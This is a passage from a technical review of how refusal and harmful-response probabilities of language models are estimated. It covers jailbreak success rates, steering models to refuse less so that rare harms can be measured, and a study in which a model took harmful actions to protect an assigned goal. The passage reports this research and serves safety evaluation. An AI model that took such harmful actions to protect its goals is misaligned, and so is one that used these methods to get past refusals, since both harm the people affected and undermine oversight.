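In Park and colleagues' tests, S at the first token was too high to take at face value. They tried three kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, on four models. The average S was positive for all twelve combinations, although only 40% of the attacks succeeded overall. For one type of attack on Llama-3.1-8B, S averaged 1.45 and the attack succeeded on 5% of prompts. Other features of the lists could also inflate S, since breaking "Step 1" into tokens adds the digit 1, which is common in all kinds of text. Park and colleagues don't treat raw values as comparable between models, and rescale them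 using harmful and harmless reference prompts.

S is more useful for ranking responses from one model. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attack from the whole set, the successful one has the higher S before the first token 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging S over the first five tokens raises this to 77%, slightly better than the 75% from searching for refusal keywords. For individual pairs of model and attack, the five-token figure ranged from 52% to 96%, and it was close to guessing for two of the three attacks on Qwen2.5-7B.

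### Models that reason before answering

As noted earlier, the first token from a reasoning model begins its chain of thought, not its reply. The probability of refusal is then an average over everything the model might have thought:

P(F) = Σ_z P(z) × P(F | z)

where z is one possible text of the reasoning and P(F | z) is the probability of refusing after it. The judged rate needs no adjustment, because each sampled response includes its own reasoning. A greedy verdict follows only one chain of thought, which may not be typical.

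To use an opening-token probability, the evaluator can sample many chains of thought, find the probability of "I can't" at the start of the reply after each one, and average these probabilities. The evaluator has to average them before taking the logarithm. If the probability is 0.9 after one chain and 0.001 after another, the mean is 0.45. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.03, which makes a model that refuses about half the time look as if it almost never refuses.

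This procedure loses most of the savings in computation, because generating the reasoning usually takes the most computation. Switching the reasoning off avoids this, and Howard and colleagues did so for five of their models, as did Epifantsev and colleagues for Qwen3-8B. Their figures therefore describe how these models reply without thinking first. A model that recognises a harmful request only after some reasoning would refuse more often in normal use than in such a test.

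### When the provider withholds probabilities

Many commercial providers reveal probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or for none at all. Park and colleagues state that the top 20 tokens are not enough to compute S, because it needs ten logits from each list and most of those will usually rank lower.

Some interfaces let the user add a constant b to the logit of a chosen token, and this can recover a hidden probability. By the softmax formula, the addition multiplies the token's odds against everything else by e^b and leaves the odds among the other tokens alone. If the token then appears with probability p′, its original odds were

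p / (1 − p) = e^(−b) × p′ / (1 − p′)

Suppose "Sorry" is not among the top 20 tokens, and adding 5 to its logit makes it appear with probability 0.2. Its new odds are 0.25. Adding 5 to the logit multiplied the odds by e^5, or about 148, so the original odds were 0.25 / 148 and the original probability was about 0.0017. This works only if the provider's reported probabilities reflect the added constant, and it takes a separate query for each token.

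If the provider reveals nothing, the evaluator has to sample. With 400 responses to a prompt, the standard error of a refusal rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points. The evaluator can use the same responses to estimate both P(F) and q, the share of refusals that begin with a given common wording. If 240 of the 400 responses are refusals and 60 of those begin with "I can't", the estimates are 0.60 and 0.25. Both estimates apply only to the temperature and truncation settings that the provider uses, which it may not disclose.

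## Harmful-completion probabilities

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still give a harmless answer, because it may misunderstand the request, change the subject or write something too vague to help anyone. So an evaluator can't find the probability of a harmful response by subtracting the refusal rate from one.

The probability of a harmful completion is harder to estimate from a single wording than the probability of a refusal. Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways, whereas a harmful answer may be hundreds of words long, and almost any of those words could have been different. The probability of a harmful completion is also usually small, so most methods need a lot of compute to estimate it.

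### The sum over harmful responses

Let y be a complete response to a prompt x, and let J(y) be 1 if a judge would call the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The quantity we want is

H(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every y with J(y) = 1

The harmful-completion probability H is the family probability P(F), the sum of the probabilities of all responses the judge would flag. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines the same sum for responses of a fixed number of tokens. No term in the sum is negative, so the probability of any one flagged response is a lower bound on H.

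The bound can be very loose. Suppose a harmful answer has 1,000 wordings and the model gives each a probability of one in a million. Then H is one in a thousand, and a score based on one wording is too low by 6.9 (ln 1,000) on the natural-log scale. If users send the prompt a million times, the model will produce about a thousand harmful replies, whereas the single-wording score predicts about one.

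Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured a gap of this kind for memorised text. They gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and computed the probability that it would continue with the exact original words, which was 0.143. Two near-copies had probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067, so the three together had at least 0.358, a difference of 0.92 on the log scale. In some other passages the exact text had no probability at all, while near-copies totalled over 0.85. (Cooper and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so one unlikely token is enough to rule out the exact text.)

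A single-wording score should work close to its best on memorised text, because the model has learned one particular string. When the model composes a harmful answer afresh, there is no such string, so the answer's probability is presumably spread much more widely across different wordings.

### Scoring one fixed answer

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests on a few hundred queries to try to predict the worst behaviour a model would show over tens of thousands. They needed the probability that each query would produce harmful instructions, which they approximated in three ways.

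The method that needs the least compute takes one prewritten harmful sentence per topic and computes its probability in a single pass through the model. Another method computes the probability of one informative keyword in that sentence, given the query and the words before the keyword. The method that needs the most compute samples many responses and counts how many contain the keyword anywhere.

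The first measure is a lower bound on H, provided that a reply beginning with the sentence is harmful whatever follows. The keyword measure is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because it leaves out the probability that the model writes the opening words. If the model writes them with probability 0.001 and then the keyword with probability 0.9, the measure is 0.9, but replies that begin this way add only 0.0009 to H. Jones and colleagues note that the keyword measure applies only when a user can write the start of the model's reply. Sampling counts any paraphrase that contains the keyword, but it would also count a refusal that mentions the keyword.

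Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed sentence misses other correct answers, including the same instruction with its parts in a different order. They used it for most of their experiments because it took little compute, then checked the method by sampling 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. Forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average with sampling, compared with about 50 with the fixed sentences. But this comparison favors sampling, because a nonzero rate from 500 samples can't be lower than 0.002, whereas the probability of a fixed sentence can be wrong by many more orders of magnitude.

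Splitting also affects the forecast itself, and the effect doesn't cancel even when a sentence's share of the harmful probability is constant. The method assumes that −log p for the riskiest query falls as a power of the number of queries, so the forecast probability approaches one as that number grows. But if a sentence always holds a thousandth of the harmful probability, its own probability can never exceed 0.001. Its −log p is the whole family's plus a constant, and a power law plus a constant is no longer a power law, so the sentence and the family can't both follow the assumed pattern exactly.

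### Sampling and exact intervals

A judged rate counts every paraphrase that the judge recognises, but measuring rare harm this way takes many samples. An event with probability μ occurs on average once in 1/μ attempts (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). If H is 0.001, a run of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing no harmful response. Cooper and colleagues calculate that about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability 0.01 at least once. To estimate a probability of 0.001 reliably, they recommend about 100,000 samples, which gives a standard error of a tenth of the true value.

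A run with no harmful responses still tells us something. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. If none of n samples is harmful, the interval runs from zero to

1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 99% confidence, α/2 is 0.005:

| Samples, none harmful | Upper limit on H |
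|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.53% |
| 10,000 | 0.053% |
| 100,000 | 0.0053% |

An evaluator who sees no harm in 1,000 responses therefore can't rule out that one response in 190 is harmful. Showing that H is below one in a million would take about 5.3 million harmless responses to a single prompt.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small number of samples can miss. They put 313 plainly harmful requests to five models, first with greedy decoding and then with 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1. The table gives the percentage of requests for which an automated judge flagged at least one response:

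| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe under greedy decoding but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 samples. The last column is roughly the share of requests with H above 0.0001, not the rate of harmful responses, because a request with H of 0.0001 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. The column would also include a request if the judge wrongly judged a single response harmful.

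### Adding up the branches of a pruned tree

An evaluator can search for rare responses instead of waiting for them to turn up. Every possible reply is a path through a tree, where each branch is a token with a known probability. H is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful paths. The full tree is too large to search, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives over a billion possible two-token openings.

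Kapoor and colleagues use a method called bounded continuation analysis, which follows only the most probable tokens at each point, adding tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or there are k of them. A judge labels the text each path produces, and the method adds up the probabilities of the paths labelled harmful. Unlike top-p sampling, it doesn't rescale the probabilities of the tokens it keeps, and it treats the discarded probability as unknown.

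They applied this to 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. All four models had a harmful-response rate of 0% under greedy decoding, but the harmful probability in their trees differed by two orders of magnitude:

| Model | Harmful responses, greedy decoding | Harmful probability found in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 |
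| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0.002 |

If the threshold α is reached at every step, the surviving paths in such a tree hold at least α^L of the model's probability after L tokens. This lower bound falls quickly with length. Keeping 95% per step guarantees only 36% coverage after 20 steps and 0.6% after 100. Guaranteeing that at most 0.1% is left unexplored after 20 steps would require a threshold of about 0.99995.

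Kapoor and colleagues used a threshold of 0.99 and trees eight tokens deep, which would guarantee that each tree covers at least 92% of the probability. But they also kept at most two tokens per step, so the guarantee fails wherever the two most likely tokens together hold less than 99%. Even with the guarantee, a tree could miss up to 8% of the probability, almost 40 times the harmful probability found for Llama.

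Pruning is also unfair to behaviours that have many wordings. Suppose two models each refuse with probability 0.90, always with the same first token, and give a harmful answer with probability 0.10. One model begins all its harmful answers with the same token, while the other splits them evenly among ten tokens. After a single step, the tree contains these harmful probabilities:

| Pruning rule | One harmful opening | Ten harmful openings |
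|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| α = 0.99, no cap | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| α = 0.95, no cap | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| α = 0.99, at most two tokens | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In the last row, one model looks ten times as dangerous as the other, although they are equally likely to give a harmful answer. If the probability also splits at later tokens, the undercounts multiply.

The figures for all four models are lower bounds, which affects how to compare them. Mistral's is 0.211, so if the judge is right, its greedy refusals do hide a substantial tendency to comply. The true values for the other three could be much higher, and the published table doesn't give the discarded probability that would show how much higher.

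Another limitation is that the trees are only eight tokens deep. Eight tokens are about six words, too few to contain much harmful information, so the judge has to guess from the opening how the reply will continue. To test these guesses against complete responses, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 540 adversarial versions of the requests. The rank correlation between the tree's estimate and the sampled harm rate ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across models. So the method ranks prompts reasonably well, but the correlation doesn't show that its probabilities are accurate.

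### Lower bounds from a partial search

Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree, but claim only a lower bound on H. The harmful paths in any part of the tree are a subset of all the harmful paths, so their total probability can't exceed H. The search uses the model's internal activations to predict which branches lead to harm, and a wrong prediction loosens the bound but doesn't make it false.

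The search saves work by assuming that a reply with a harmful beginning is harmful whatever comes next. It can then stop at that beginning and count the total probability of all its continuations. Paraphrases that differ only after the harmful beginning therefore need no separate search, but those that differ earlier lie on other branches.

The resulting lower bounds are tiny. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B answered a question about robbing a bank, and the best lower bound on the probability of a harmful response was 0.0000013. With the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses and gave an upper limit of 0.10. The true probability could be anywhere between these numbers, which differ by a factor of about 75,000. The upper limit is high mostly because the budget was small. By the formula above, a limit of 0.10 corresponds to only about 35 responses.

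In the other three experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three keywords. This rule makes partial replies easy to check, but it misses harmful paraphrases that avoid the keywords and counts warnings that use them as harmful. The bounds also apply only when each token is sampled from the 10 or 20 most likely. Truncation raises the probabilities of the tokens it keeps, so the bounds may not hold for the untruncated model.

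Cooper and colleagues had much better results with a similar idea. Their method, a form of beam search, extends the 20 most probable partial texts at each step and adds up the probabilities of the near-copies it finds. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, it recovered 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, using about as much computation as 20 samples. The method suits memorised text because a few strings hold most of the probability. With 1,000 equally likely harmful wordings that diverge within the first few tokens, a search that kept 20 of them would find 2% of H.

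A partial search of a model's completions can prove that the probability of a harmful completion exceeds some threshold, but not that the model is safe. Proving safety would require an upper bound on that probability, and any completion the search skipped might be harmful.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare responses common and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weights each response by how much less likely it was under the original. If q(y) is the probability of a response under the altered model, then

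H = average of J(y) × p(y) / q(y), over responses sampled from q

If the altered model produces a harmful response 100 times as often as the original model does, that response counts as 1/100 of a response. This weighting exactly cancels the effect of the alteration, so the estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful response the original can.

Angell and colleagues create the altered model by steering the original to refuse less. They present this partly as a replacement for the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues used. With 1,000 samples per request, its estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and they estimated probabilities near 0.0001 from 500 samples, a number that would usually include no harmful completions under ordinary sampling.

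In principle this counts every wording, but a finite sample can miss a large part of the total if the altered model favours some wordings over others. Suppose the original model has two harmful answers, each with probability 0.001, so H is 0.002. The altered model writes the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.0001. In 500 samples, the first will appear about 250 times with a weight of 0.002, which contributes about 0.001 to the estimate. The second has only a 5% chance of appearing. If it does, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.021. The estimate is correct on average, but 95% of the time it is about half of H, and nothing in the sample shows that an answer is missing.

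Angell and colleagues reduce this risk in two ways. They mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, so that no response the original might generate becomes too rare. They can also switch back to the original model after the first part of a reply. The original then generates the rest with its own probabilities, so paraphrases that differ only in that part need no correction.

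The ideal altered model would write only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the original model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains that nobody can simply build this model, because doing so would require knowing, at each token, the probability that the response will end up harmful. Before the first token, that probability is H, the quantity being estimated.

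The check against ordinary sampling also can't cover the rarest cases. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 suggest a probability of 0.001, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues excluded requests from the comparison if none of the 10,000 samples was harmful. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and these depend entirely on whether the altered model covered the right wordings.

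H can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. One request to Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated harm probability of 0.00000013 in its original form and 0.28 in its worst rewording. An accurate estimate of H for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to H for another. The highest of 25 estimates will tend to be too high by chance, though ordinary sampling from the worst rewordings did produce harmful responses sooner.

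### From a label to an action

Some safety tests avoid paraphrase by asking the model to choose between two labels, one for a harmful action and one for refusing it. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested whether the label predicts what Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct does. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harmful actions to make 252 conflicts in which the model could achieve its goal only by taking the harmful action.

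The model first chose a label. Then, with its choice still in the transcript, it had to issue a command that either carried out the harmful action or declined it. The researchers also inserted each label themselves, so they could see what followed a choice that the model would rarely make. If w is the probability of the harmful label, then

P(harmful action) = w × q₁ + (1 − w) × q₀

where q₁ is the chance of a harmful action after the harmful label and q₀ is the chance after the refusal label. They estimated q₁ at 0.981 and q₀ at 0.034. These two constants, together with w, predicted actions almost as well as a model that allowed them to vary between conflicts.

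The label is therefore a good guide to the action when w is large, but not when w is close to zero. If the harmful label has a probability of 0.0001, the formula still gives a harmful action a probability of 0.034, about 340 times higher. A label score can't support a claim that harm is rarer than q₀, and estimating q₀ requires observing actions.

The close match may also depend on the model having just committed itself to a label. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and changed only the form of the answer:

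| Form of answer | Reached either outcome | Harmful share of those | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of label | 1 (by design) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Free text | 0.917 | 0.521 | 0.478 |
| Command | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.738 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it. Asking for a command seems to have changed the model's decision. Commands were harmful much more often than label choices, and paraphrase can't explain the difference because the judge accepted any wording of either outcome. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent will do therefore has to test it with the commands it will use.

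The same factors help interpret a low harm rate. When the model had to work through a simulated mailbox and discover the conflict itself, it took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs. But 84% of runs reached neither outcome, and about one in six of the rest was harmful. The model usually did not reach a decision, so a more capable version might cause harm more often without being more willing to.

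### Judge errors when harm is rare

All these methods except the fixed sentence need something to decide which responses are harmful, usually another language model. Adding up more wordings doesn't correct its mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the expected fraction of responses that a judge flags as

flagged = H × sensitivity + (1 − H) × (1 − specificity)

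where sensitivity is the fraction of harmful responses the judge flags and specificity is the fraction of harmless ones it passes. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, which sounds very accurate:

| True H | Fraction flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.104 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 49% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 1% |

As H falls, the flagged fraction levels off at the false-positive rate of 0.01 and no longer reflects the model's behaviour. Judging every response makes the estimate eleven times too high at H = 0.001, whereas measuring the probability of only one of 1,000 wordings made it 1,000 times too low.

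If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the equation for H. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with error rates estimated from responses that people have also labelled. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead uses the equation to adjust the pass mark of a test. With this judge, to show that H is below 0.001, we have to show that the flagged fraction is below 0.01094. A perfectly safe model would have a flagged fraction of 0.01.

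When harm is rare, the correction needs a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. An estimate of 0.01 based on 1,000 labelled harmless responses has a standard error of about 0.003, which is three times the H we are trying to measure. It is usually more practical to have people check every flagged response, because there are few of them. This removes the false positives but doesn't find the harmful responses that the judge missed.

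Real judges can do much worse than the one in the table. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, mostly from attempts to get past models' safeguards, and had people label them. People rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so 22% of the flags were correct. (The paper gives these counts but swaps their percentages.) Some of the attacks produce distorted text that is hard to judge, so a larger share of flags may be correct for ordinary prompts.

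Angell and colleagues used the same family of judge, with a stricter cut-off and unmodified requests. Their count of requests with at least one flagged response is especially sensitive to false positives, because each request has 10,000 chances to produce one. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. The judge flagged 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that the false-positive rate on its responses is lower, at most about one in 50,000 if every request is equally prone to errors. But models refuse in different styles, and a judge may misclassify some styles more often than others, so the rate for Olmo may not apply to Llama or Qwen.

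Judge errors also depend on wording, which matters most for methods that add up a few likely paths. If the model gives one refusal a probability of 0.2 and the judge misclassifies it as compliance, the harmful total rises by 0.2. In an eight-token tree, the judge might have to classify a response from only "I understand you're looking for information about". It would be worth checking by hand which paths make up most of the 0.211 that Kapoor and colleagues found for Mistral, since at most 256 can remain for each request.

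## Attribution scores

Attribution methods estimate how much each possible cause contributed to a model's output. The causes may be words in the prompt, components inside the network or examples in the training data. Safety researchers use these methods to find out, for example, which phrase in a request triggered a refusal or which training examples led the model to refuse.

Every attribution method explains a number, called the target. Researchers often choose the logit or log-probability of one wording, which is a single-wording score. An attribution score depends on how the target changes when a cause changes, so a constant within-family share would cancel out. But many prompt words and model components affect phrasing, so a single-wording target can give them positive or negative scores for a decision they did not affect.

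### Choosing a target

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things: the score to explain, the output it concerns, the process that generates the output, what stays fixed, and which features can receive credit. In tests on 120 trivia questions with a small open model, explaining the logit, log-probability or probability of the same token produced rankings of prompt tokens with correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with one another.

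*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes additions to Captum, an open-source attribution library. If the user supplies a reply to explain, Captum's default target is the log-probability of that exact string. Choosing a different target is harder because users have to know that they need their own target function and then write it.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) builds the single string into its definition. It samples a reply r and scores each prompt token by

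A = ln [P(r | prompt) / P(r | prompt without the token)]

Suppose that the word "please" has no effect on whether a model refuses a request, but makes it more apologetic:

| | "Sorry" | "I can't" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "please" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Without "please" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The word "please" scores +0.69 (ln 2) if the sampled reply is "Sorry" and −0.69 if it is "I can't". Averaging over many sampled replies doesn't fix this. The average is 0.6 × 0.69 − 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.21, even though "please" leaves the refusal rate at 90%.

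The log-probability of a word splits into two terms, log p(w) = log P(F) + log q(w). Many attribution methods are linear, meaning that the score for a sum of two targets is the sum of their separate scores. Integrated gradients, the method in Nguyen's tests, is linear because it adds up the target's gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. With such a method, each input word's score for log p("Sorry") is its score for refusing plus its score for choosing "Sorry" as the way to refuse, and the researcher sees only the total.

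### How each target responds to a change in a logit

The log-probability of token i is

log p(i) = u_i − ln Σ_k exp(u_k)

Take the derivative with respect to the logit u_j. The first term contributes 1 if j is i and nothing otherwise. The second contributes −exp(u_j) / Σ_k exp(u_k), which is −p(j). So

∂ log p(i) / ∂u_j = 1 − p(i) if j = i, and −p(j) otherwise

Raising any other token's logit lowers the target in proportion to that token's probability. This holds whether the token belongs to a synonym or a compliant reply, so raising a common synonym's logit lowers the target more than raising a rare one's.

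The log-odds of the whole family F are

L(F) = ln Σ_{k in F} exp(u_k) − ln Σ_{k not in F} exp(u_k)

The same calculation gives

∂L(F) / ∂u_j = q(j) if j is in F, and −p(j) / (1 − P(F)) otherwise

A share q(j) is never negative, so raising the logit of any refusal can't lower this score.

Suppose a model starts its reply with "I can't" with probability 0.45, "Sorry" with 0.45 and "Sure" with 0.10, and each opening is one token. The gradient of log p("I can't") with respect to the logits is 0.55 for "I can't", −0.45 for "Sorry" and −0.10 for "Sure". The gradient of the family log-odds is 0.5, 0.5 and −1, in the same order. A component's score is the sum of the changes it makes to the logits, each multiplied by the gradient for that logit.

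One component only switches style, adding 1 to the logit of "Sorry" and subtracting 1 from that of "I can't". Its score on log p("I can't") is −0.55 − 0.45 = −1, as if it strongly opposed refusal. On the family log-odds it scores −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Another component raises both refusals by 1. It scores only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on log p("I can't"), but 1 on the family log-odds. The table adds a third component and two more targets:

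| Target | Switches from "I can't" to "Sorry" | Raises both refusals | Raises only "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p("I can't") | −1 | 0.10 | −0.45 |
| Logit of "I can't" minus logit of "Sure" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| log P(F) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Family log-odds | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

These scores contain two separate errors. The −1 in the first column comes from splitting, and only the targets that sum over both refusals avoid it. The 0.10 in the second column comes from saturation. The model already refuses 90% of the time, so log P(F) has little room to rise, and the score would still be 0.10 if "I can't" had the full 0.90 probability. Measuring log-odds or a logit difference fixes saturation, whether or not the target sums over both refusals. In the last column, the score for log p("I can't") has the wrong sign, because the component makes refusal more likely.

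These scores are accurate only for small changes. A full-size style switch would raise the refusal rate from 0.90 to 0.93, because exponentiating makes the gain in "Sorry" larger than the loss in "I can't". A switch a tenth as large would leave the rate at almost exactly 0.90.

### Metrics in activation patching

In 2023 and 2024, researchers debated which target to use in activation patching. In this technique, researchers run a model on two similar prompts, copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measure how the output changes. A large change suggests that the component matters for whatever differs between the prompts.

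In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared metrics on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found two attention heads that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads using logit difference but only one using probability. In the altered prompt, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that. The cut-off for detection was a drop of 0.027, and the missed head lowered the probability by 0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability.

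This is saturation at the bottom of the scale. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes saturation at the top, where the log-probability of the right answer barely rises once it is the model's first choice. The paper also notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logits suit the network better than probabilities because its components add their outputs together, so a component can add a fixed amount to a logit more easily than to a probability.

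They also argue that subtracting a rival answer's logit makes the score more specific. A head that raises the logits of all names helps "Mary" but doesn't help work out who received the book, and subtracting the logit of "John" cancels its effect. The two names are rival answers, not synonyms. With refusals, the same cancellation can do harm, because subtracting the logit of "Sorry" from that of "I can't" would cancel every component that raises refusal as a whole and leave only those that affect style. Subtracting the logit of "Sure" avoids that, but it still gives the style switch a score of −1, as the table shows.

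Heimersheim and Nanda come closest to describing the synonym problem in their discussion of inhibition. The log-probability of an answer can rise because its own logit rises or because the logits of other likely tokens fall, and the metric doesn't distinguish the two. They are mainly concerned with which mechanism is responsible. But if the other likely token is a synonym, the score can also have the wrong sign. In the running example, a component that lowers only the logit of "Sorry" by 1 scores +0.45 on log p("I can't"), although it makes refusal less likely.

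One token's raw logit doesn't saturate, but it includes an arbitrary constant. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that GPT-2's raw target logits are around −100, which is largely an offset that the softmax cancels. An attribution method that divides up the raw logit would mostly explain this offset, so the paper subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary. Because that average covers tens of thousands of tokens, raising a synonym's logit barely lowers the target's score. However, it doesn't add to the score either, and the style switch still scores −1.

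Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) reported both logits and probabilities in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, a study of multiple-choice questions. Logits can reveal components that lower an answer's score, while probabilities show how the answer ranks against the rest of the vocabulary and allow comparisons between models. The models they studied answered with letters, which have no real synonyms.

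Logit differences are therefore well justified for the tasks these researchers used, where the right answer was a name, a city or a letter. For refusals, they solve the saturation problem but don't correct for probability splitting among paraphrases.

### Tracing refusals to training examples

The clearest example of a single-wording target in safety research is the study by Habibi and colleagues, who wanted to know how individual training examples change the way Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct decides whether to refuse. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into more interpretable features, and picked 75 features that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts log p("I can't") from these features. Its weights are

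W = U⁻¹ Xᵀ Y

where X holds the feature activations for each prompt, Y holds the values of log p("I can't"), and U is XᵀX plus a penalty that discourages large weights. For each of 200 training examples, they simulated one step of training and estimated how the weights would change.

The weights are linear in Y, so the identity for log p carries straight over:

W = U⁻¹ Xᵀ log P(F) + U⁻¹ Xᵀ log q

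The first part describes which features are associated with refusing, and the second describes which are associated with saying "I can't" when refusing. A feature that leads the model to refuse with "Sorry" can get a negative weight, as can one that leads it to comply. The study's overall influence score multiplies the change in each weight by the weight itself, so phrasing can affect both factors.

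This matters for one of the main findings. Several features that detect harmful content have large negative weights, which Habibi and colleagues take as evidence that the model doesn't reliably refuse such content. They checked this for a feature that responds to generalisations about religious and ethnic groups. The model refused 32.0% of the 50 prompts that activated the feature most, compared with a baseline of 42.9%, so the negative weight there does seem to reflect behaviour. Without such a check, a negative weight could equally reflect a different style of refusal.

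The target sums over two spellings of "I can't" and covers about 88% of refusals. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the method will underweight training examples that affect other kinds of refusal.

They also report an AUROC of 0.764 on a balanced sample. This is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher log p("I can't") than a randomly chosen prompt the model complied with, so 0.5 would be guessing. Refusals that open with other words can explain only part of the shortfall from 1. If 88% of the refusals in the sample began with "I can't" and all of these scored above every compliant case, the AUROC would be at least 0.88, even if the other 12% came last. Some refusals that began with "I can't" must therefore have scored below compliant cases, unless refusals with other openings were much more common in the balanced sample than in the full dataset. Splitting could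 contribute to these low scores if "I can't" was only one of several likely openings for those prompts, but so could labelling errors and chance in the generated replies.

Splitting alone can't explain why the decision thresholds are so low. To turn the regression into a yes/no prediction, Habibi and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated refusals from compliance, which was −27.95, −25.71 and −28.17 in the three main experiments. They interpret these values as a sign that the log-probability of refusal is low even for prompts that the model refuses. For splitting alone to produce a log-probability of −28 on a prompt that the model always refuses, the model would have to choose among about 1.4 trillion equally likely wordings.

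Another table in the study also contradicts that reading. The average probability of "I can't" over 2,500 harmful prompts was 0.631. For the average to be that high, at least 59% of the prompts must have given the phrase a probability above 0.1, or a log-probability above −2.3. The cut-offs apply to the regression's predictions, not to the measured values. The regression has no constant term, so it predicts a log-probability of zero, or certainty of "I can't", for a prompt that activates none of the 75 features. All its other predictions are built from the active features. The cut-offs therefore probably reflect a poor fit. On harmful prompts, the regression predicted refusal with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome.

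Taking the logarithm may have made the fit worse. If "I can't" has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ on one prompt and 10⁻²⁰ on another, the targets differ by 23, although the model would almost never use the phrase on either. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 give targets that differ by only 4.6. Minimising squared error therefore favours fitting the larger differences, even when they have practically no effect on behaviour.

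### Training on the target phrase

Habibi and colleagues also began every refusal in their training examples with "I can't provide this." to match the target. This ensures that training on the examples affects the measured phrase, but part of the effect is the model learning that phrase.

The gradient shows how large this part can be. Training on "I can't" moves the logits in the direction of the gradient of log p("I can't"). Treat the three logits in the earlier example as free to move independently. A small step then changes them in the proportions 0.55, −0.45 and −0.10, and log p("I can't") rises in proportion to

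0.55² + 0.45² + 0.10² = 0.515

Of this, 0.015 comes from the rise in log P(F) and 0.500 from the rise in log q, so about 97% of the measured influence is a change of phrasing. If "I can't" began 88% of refusals instead of half, with the refusal rate still at 0.90, phrasing would account for 58%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real training steps change shared parameters, not separate logits.

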